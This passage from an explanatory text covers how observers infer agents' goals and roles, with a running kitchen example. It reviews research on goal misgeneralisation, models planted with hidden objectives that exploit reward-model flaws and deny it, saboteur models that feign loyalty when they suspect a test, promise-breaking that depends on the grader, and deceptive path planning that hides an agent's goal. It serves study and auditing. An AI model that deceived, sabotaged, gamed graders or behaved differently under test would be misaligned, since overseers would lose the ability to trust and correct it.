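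The weakest test is whether the answer stays stable when the observer repeats the inference with other random seeds or another sample of episodes. If it changes, it isn't worth interpreting. Three runs of the clustering in *ExRole* gave broadly similar roles. A stable answer can still be wrong, however. Two of the clustering methods that Silva and Chernova tried on football kept finding two roles, a result the researchers rejected as uninformative.

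A better test is whether the inferred role or goal predicts behaviour that wasn't used to infer it. Henderson and colleagues' network roles passed this test when they predicted what machines in a different organisation did. Success rules out patterns that occurred only by chance in the first sample, but it doesn't distinguish between explanations that make the same predictions. For example, an agent might serve food because it follows a rule or because it stands near the serving hatch.

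Human judges can say whether a name like "server" suits the behaviour, which a prediction test cannot show. Baker and colleagues' model matched human judgements, but a rule without any planning did almost as well. Judges also see the same behaviour as the method and may misread it in the same way. Prediction may well be the better test for trained agents with unfamiliar habits.

Testing a method on agents whose role or goal the experimenters assigned gives stronger evidence, because they can check the inference against a known answer. The SIMPLE model passed this test on most of its animated shapes, and TEMM's consistency scores come from an easy version of it. Success shows that a method can find the kinds of goals that were assigned, but it doesn't confirm what the method infers about an agent whose goal is unknown.

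The strongest test is an intervention for which rival hypotheses predict different actions. *ExRole* ran such a test by moving its roles between agents and speaking positions, and the behaviour moved with the roles. Unlike a test that uses a planted goal, an intervention tests the agent in question. However, it can only decide between hypotheses that somebody has thought of, and only for the situations tried.

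### What a result has to beat

Results from any of these tests can look impressive without a baseline. Suppose an observer counts how often each role takes each action in the kitchen's first episode, then uses those counts to predict C's actions in the second. Waiting and serving each made up a third of the server's actions, so every action C takes in episode 2 gets a probability of 1/3. A predictor that pools all three agents gives each of those actions a probability of 1/9, so knowing the role seems to improve the predictions a lot.

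One check is to shuffle the role labels among the agents. If predictions are just as accurate with the wrong labels, the benefit came from having labels at all. Here the wrong labels predict worse, because neither the cook nor the assistant ever waited or served. However, three labels can be assigned to three agents in only six ways, so the correct assignment would come out best by chance one time in six. Shuffling the labels separately in each of ten episodes gives about 60 million combinations, which makes that much less likely.

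The role also has to predict behaviour better than the agent's identity does. A predictor that knows only "this is C" gives the same 1/3, since C was the only server. The log therefore contains no evidence that knowing the role improves on knowing who is acting. To find out, the designers would have to let A serve and C assist for a while.

Claims about goals need a predictor that uses no goals. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, call a system a "device" if a direct mapping from inputs to outputs describes it, and an "agent" if a goal does. With equal priors,

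P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the average probability that models of that kind give to the observed actions. In their grid world, an agent heads for one of four coloured balloons, with occasional mistakes. A device knows only its own last move and what is in the square ahead, and has a habit for each combination.

Suppose a system takes six steps, each of which is the only best step towards the red balloon and not a best step towards any other. The goal models give this path a probability of about 0.036. If all six steps continue straight across empty floor, one habit explains them all and the device models give 0.012, so the probability that the system is an agent is only 0.75. If the path twists so that every step needs a new habit, the device models give 0.0002 and the probability that the system is an agent exceeds 0.99. C's straight walk to the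 chopping board is therefore weak evidence that C has any goal.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use chance as the baseline instead:

score = average of [log P(action | goal) − log(1/n)]

Here n is the number of available actions, and the observer sets the rationality parameter to the value that best predicts the agent's actions. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right and moves towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of its moves is −0.50 if the observer assumes the cheese is its goal and −0.69 if the observer assumes it moves at random, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69.

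This baseline is more lenient. A mouse with a fixed habit of turning towards the smell would also score 0.69. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would get the same score, because the score measures how well a goal explains behaviour, whether the agent pursues or avoids it. An observer who is allowed to invent a goal after seeing the actions can also choose one that rewards exactly those actions, which is again the problem of reward ambiguity.

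### The agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021; presented at ICML 2022) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary observation can badly mislead. Their main example was CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

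Anyone watching these episodes would probably have inferred that the agent wanted the coin. That inference would have been stable across samples and predicted further episodes, and most human judges would have accepted it. But when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was using them to pursue something other than the coin.

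An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. The researchers therefore calculated how often the trained agent would have hit an invisible coin. It hit the real coin more often than that, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

Moving the coin ruled it out as the agent's goal, but the agent could still have been heading for the end wall or simply moving right. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Yet the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, so an observer who inferred the goal from the critic would have wrongly concluded that the agent was heading for the wall.

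Another of their games tested whether an agent pursued something for its own sake or as a means to something else. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless.

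In a simple grid world, Langosco and colleagues also used the comparison between agents and devices to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. A policy that kept going to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere had a probability of 0.07.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. An observer therefore needs to know what the agent encountered in training. If two possible goals always coincided there, the reward did not favour one over the other, and more logs from the same levels won't show which one the agent learned.

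### Searching for a planted objective

By 2025, researchers were planting goals in language models and asking other people to find them. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a study from earlier that year in which four human teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model exploited flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For instance, it might add chocolate to recipes because it had learned that reward models favoured this. Three of the four teams found the objective.

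To plant the objective, researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing about 50 such flaws. They then trained it to exploit most of them, and finally to deny having the objective. They left five flaws out of the exploitation training, so the model had read about these but never practised exploiting them.

The held-out flaws test whether the goal was successfully planted. A model that aimed to please reward models would have a reason to exploit these flaws, while one that had only learned a list of habits would not. In the open-model replication, training on pairs of better and worse answers made the model exploit the held-out flaws more. Training only on high-scoring answers generalised less well. Without this check, a team could correctly report a set of habits and be marked down for missing a goal the model didn't have.

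The replica was also harder to question. In the original study, having the model write the user's next message instead of its own, in the hope that it would be less guarded, revealed information about the flaws in 1.2% of samples. Asking it to continue a third-person description of an assistant did so in 11.4%. Both methods almost always failed on the replica. The researchers found a pattern in the replica's internal activity that appeared when it exploited a flaw, but an observer with only logs couldn't check for that.

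Testing a method on a single planted goal gives little evidence of how it will do on others. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours, each in four differently trained models. An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and submitted ten guesses at its planted behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, in which another model wrote varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

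The investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator found 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest kind of model, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It found 22.2% in the hardest kind, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and had stronger training against confessing. A method such as TEMM, which finds roles imposed by a mask, could likewise fail on roles that arose by themselves.

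Some behaviours appeared only under particular conditions. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary questioning rarely uncovered this, but in two of the four versions, the investigator nearly always found it once a tool had the model write users' messages, because the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. C's chopping would be just as hard to explain if A never fell behind while anyone was watching.

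A good test also includes agents that don't have the role or goal being tested for. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. The auditor classified all five correctly, which coin tosses would do one time in 32. The saboteurs were fairly easy to catch because the researchers hadn't trained them to hide.

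Even so, the automated part of the audit identified only one saboteur. It had flagged incriminating behaviour by the others in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of transcripts. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behaviour. Analysts who summarise a team role by its most common actions face the same risk, since a few unusual episodes may be what distinguishes two goals.

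### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) combined planted goals with an intervention to test whether a model does what its users and developers want or what it thinks its grader will reward. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's work. Both kinds of model act alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, just as agents seeking the coin and agents seeking the end of the level act alike in CoinRun when the coin is at the end.

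The researchers changed what the model believed. They wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the copies couldn't simply imitate an example. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the measure is

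gap = R(grader wants f, users want the opposite) − R(users want f, grader wants the opposite)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader.

Changing only the model's belief about the grader wouldn't have been enough, because a model that learns the grader likes a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. In early trials, versions of the model with different targets all responded about equally to documents about the grader's preferences. Making the grader's preferences conflict with the users' removes this explanation.

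To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target in every comparison. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's leanings. That is plausible, but a method biased towards the grader would give the same result.

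Comparing stages of one model's training is safer, because a bias in the documents should affect every stage. The researchers used four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. The results changed much less over training when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership.

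They then tested the model on a higher-stakes choice. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
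| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted. In a second task, which involved falsifying a report, this dependence also grew with training. An observer who had only seen the checkpoint keep its promises could easily have concluded that it valued honesty.

These results come from one training run. The method can't detect loyalty to a party that nobody included, and a gap near zero is hard to interpret because the model may not have recalled the documents while working. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably.

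### Testing C in the kitchen

Such tests are harder to apply to a group. Langosco and colleagues say that multi-agent systems don't fit naturally into the division between agents and devices. Part of the difficulty is that the agents react to each other. If the designers slow A down, B may change its behaviour, and C may respond to B. If all three agents run on one network, retraining C to hold a new belief will change A and B too.

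The designers could get around this by replacing A and B with programs that imitate them but work at a set pace. They could then vary who needs help. In each condition below, there is no finished dish at the hatch, so C has nothing to serve. The table gives the action that each explanation of C's chopping predicts.

| Explanation | A slow, B out of chopped food | A slow, B well stocked | B slow | Nobody slow |
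|---|---|---|---|---|
| C helps whoever is behind | chop | chop | cook | wait |
| C wants another dish to serve | chop | wait | cook | wait |
| C chops when it sees a pile of raw food | chop | chop | wait | wait |
| C chops whenever it has nothing to serve | chop | chop | chop | chop |

All four explanations predict that C will chop in the first condition, so seeing C chop when A is struggling would not distinguish between them. The second condition distinguishes an agent that helps A from one that wants dishes. The third tests whether C still chops when B needs help instead of A. The explanation based on a pile of raw food does not attribute a goal to C, so it is the device baseline for this experiment.

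The designers should first check that C can cook. If it never learned how, a helpful C might do nothing when B is slow, so the designers would have to give it another way to help. They should also remove any mask that prevents chopping, and avoid slowing A more than it ever slowed in training. If C then wanders aimlessly, the experiment has exceeded its skills and is weak evidence about its goal.

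Each condition needs many episodes, with the conditions run in random order. Suppose C chops in 16 of 20 episodes when A is slow and B has run out, but in only 4 of 20 when B is slow. If the designers randomly shuffled the condition labels of these 40 episodes, they would get a difference at least this large in the same direction about once in 5,500 shuffles. Repeating the experiment with teams from other training runs would show whether such agents usually behave this way or whether it is a convention of this one team.

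The experiment tests C's goal, which may differ from the team's. To test the team's goal, the designers could remove C and keep the real A and B. If A or B starts serving, the team's behaviour seems directed at getting dishes to tables, regardless of who serves them. If plates pile up at the hatch, the earlier success may have depended on three separate habits that happened to fit together.

If C is a language model, the designers could also use Højmark and colleagues' method. One copy of C would learn that the grader rewards staying in role but its teammates want it to help them, and another would learn the reverse. Højmark and colleagues tested models working alone, so someone would first have to check that the method can detect a planted loyalty to teammates.

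### Agents that mislead the observer

All this assumes that the agent isn't trying to mislead anyone. Research on deceptive planning studies how an agent should move if it knows that someone is inferring its goal. *Planning for Attacker Entrapment in Adversarial Settings* (2023) explains the distinction that Masters and Sardina brought to the subject in 2017 between simulation, which is "showing the false", as in telling a lie, and dissimulation, which is "hiding the real", as in leaving something out.

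*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) sets out a theory of deception. A step is deceptive if the observer still thinks, after seeing it, that some other goal is at least as likely as the true one. Every path has a last deceptive point, after which the observer thinks the true goal is the most likely. Once the agent is close enough to its goal, deception is no longer worthwhile and the agent should go straight there.

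An agent can hide its goal without lengthening its route. Suppose the board and the hatch are four steps apart on the same wall, and C starts six steps back from the midpoint between them. The shortest route to either takes eight steps. If C walks straight to the wall and then turns towards the board, an observer using inverse planning will rate the two goals equally likely for the first six steps, and will see no detour to arouse suspicion. Simulation would take more steps, because C would have to start towards the hatch and come back.

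The theory assumes a naive observer who takes each step at face value. An observer who suspects deception can give less weight to early steps and more to those near a possible goal, where misleading moves require longer detours. Most of the theory also assumes that the observer only watches, as *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) points out. In the kitchen, an observer could instead block the middle of the wall, so that C had to choose a side sooner. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) notes that earlier optimisation methods mostly dealt with one agent in an unchanging environment. A team can also use one member as a decoy for another.

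Language models can also mislead an observer by recognising a test and behaving differently in it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A supposed employee pressured one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs to release a model without authorisation. The saboteur reasoned that this might be a test and that refusing could earn trust it could use for sabotage later, then refused. Someone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as evidence of loyalty, and the auditors avoided this mistake only because they could read the reasoning.

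An agent's reasoning isn't always available or complete. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. When Højmark and colleagues described a conflict between grader and users in the prompt, some models recognised it as a test and sided with the users or developers because they thought the evaluators wanted that answer. This was one reason the researchers instilled beliefs about the conflict through training instead.

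*EvalDetectBench* (2026) is a benchmark that measures how aware leading models are of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines how models represent this awareness, when they express it and how to control it. An observer who knows which cues a model treats as signs of a test can run the same experiment with and without them. If C helps A only when the kitchen looks like a test, its goal may be to appear helpful to the testers.

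Instead of staging a test, the designers could search ordinary logs for times when A happened to fall behind. C would have no artificial setting to notice, but the designers could not control what else differed on those occasions, such as how busy the kitchen was. Training new beliefs into a model may not remain a way to avoid detection. Højmark and colleagues warn that more capable models might notice that someone has altered their beliefs and suppress the behaviour that would reveal what they want.
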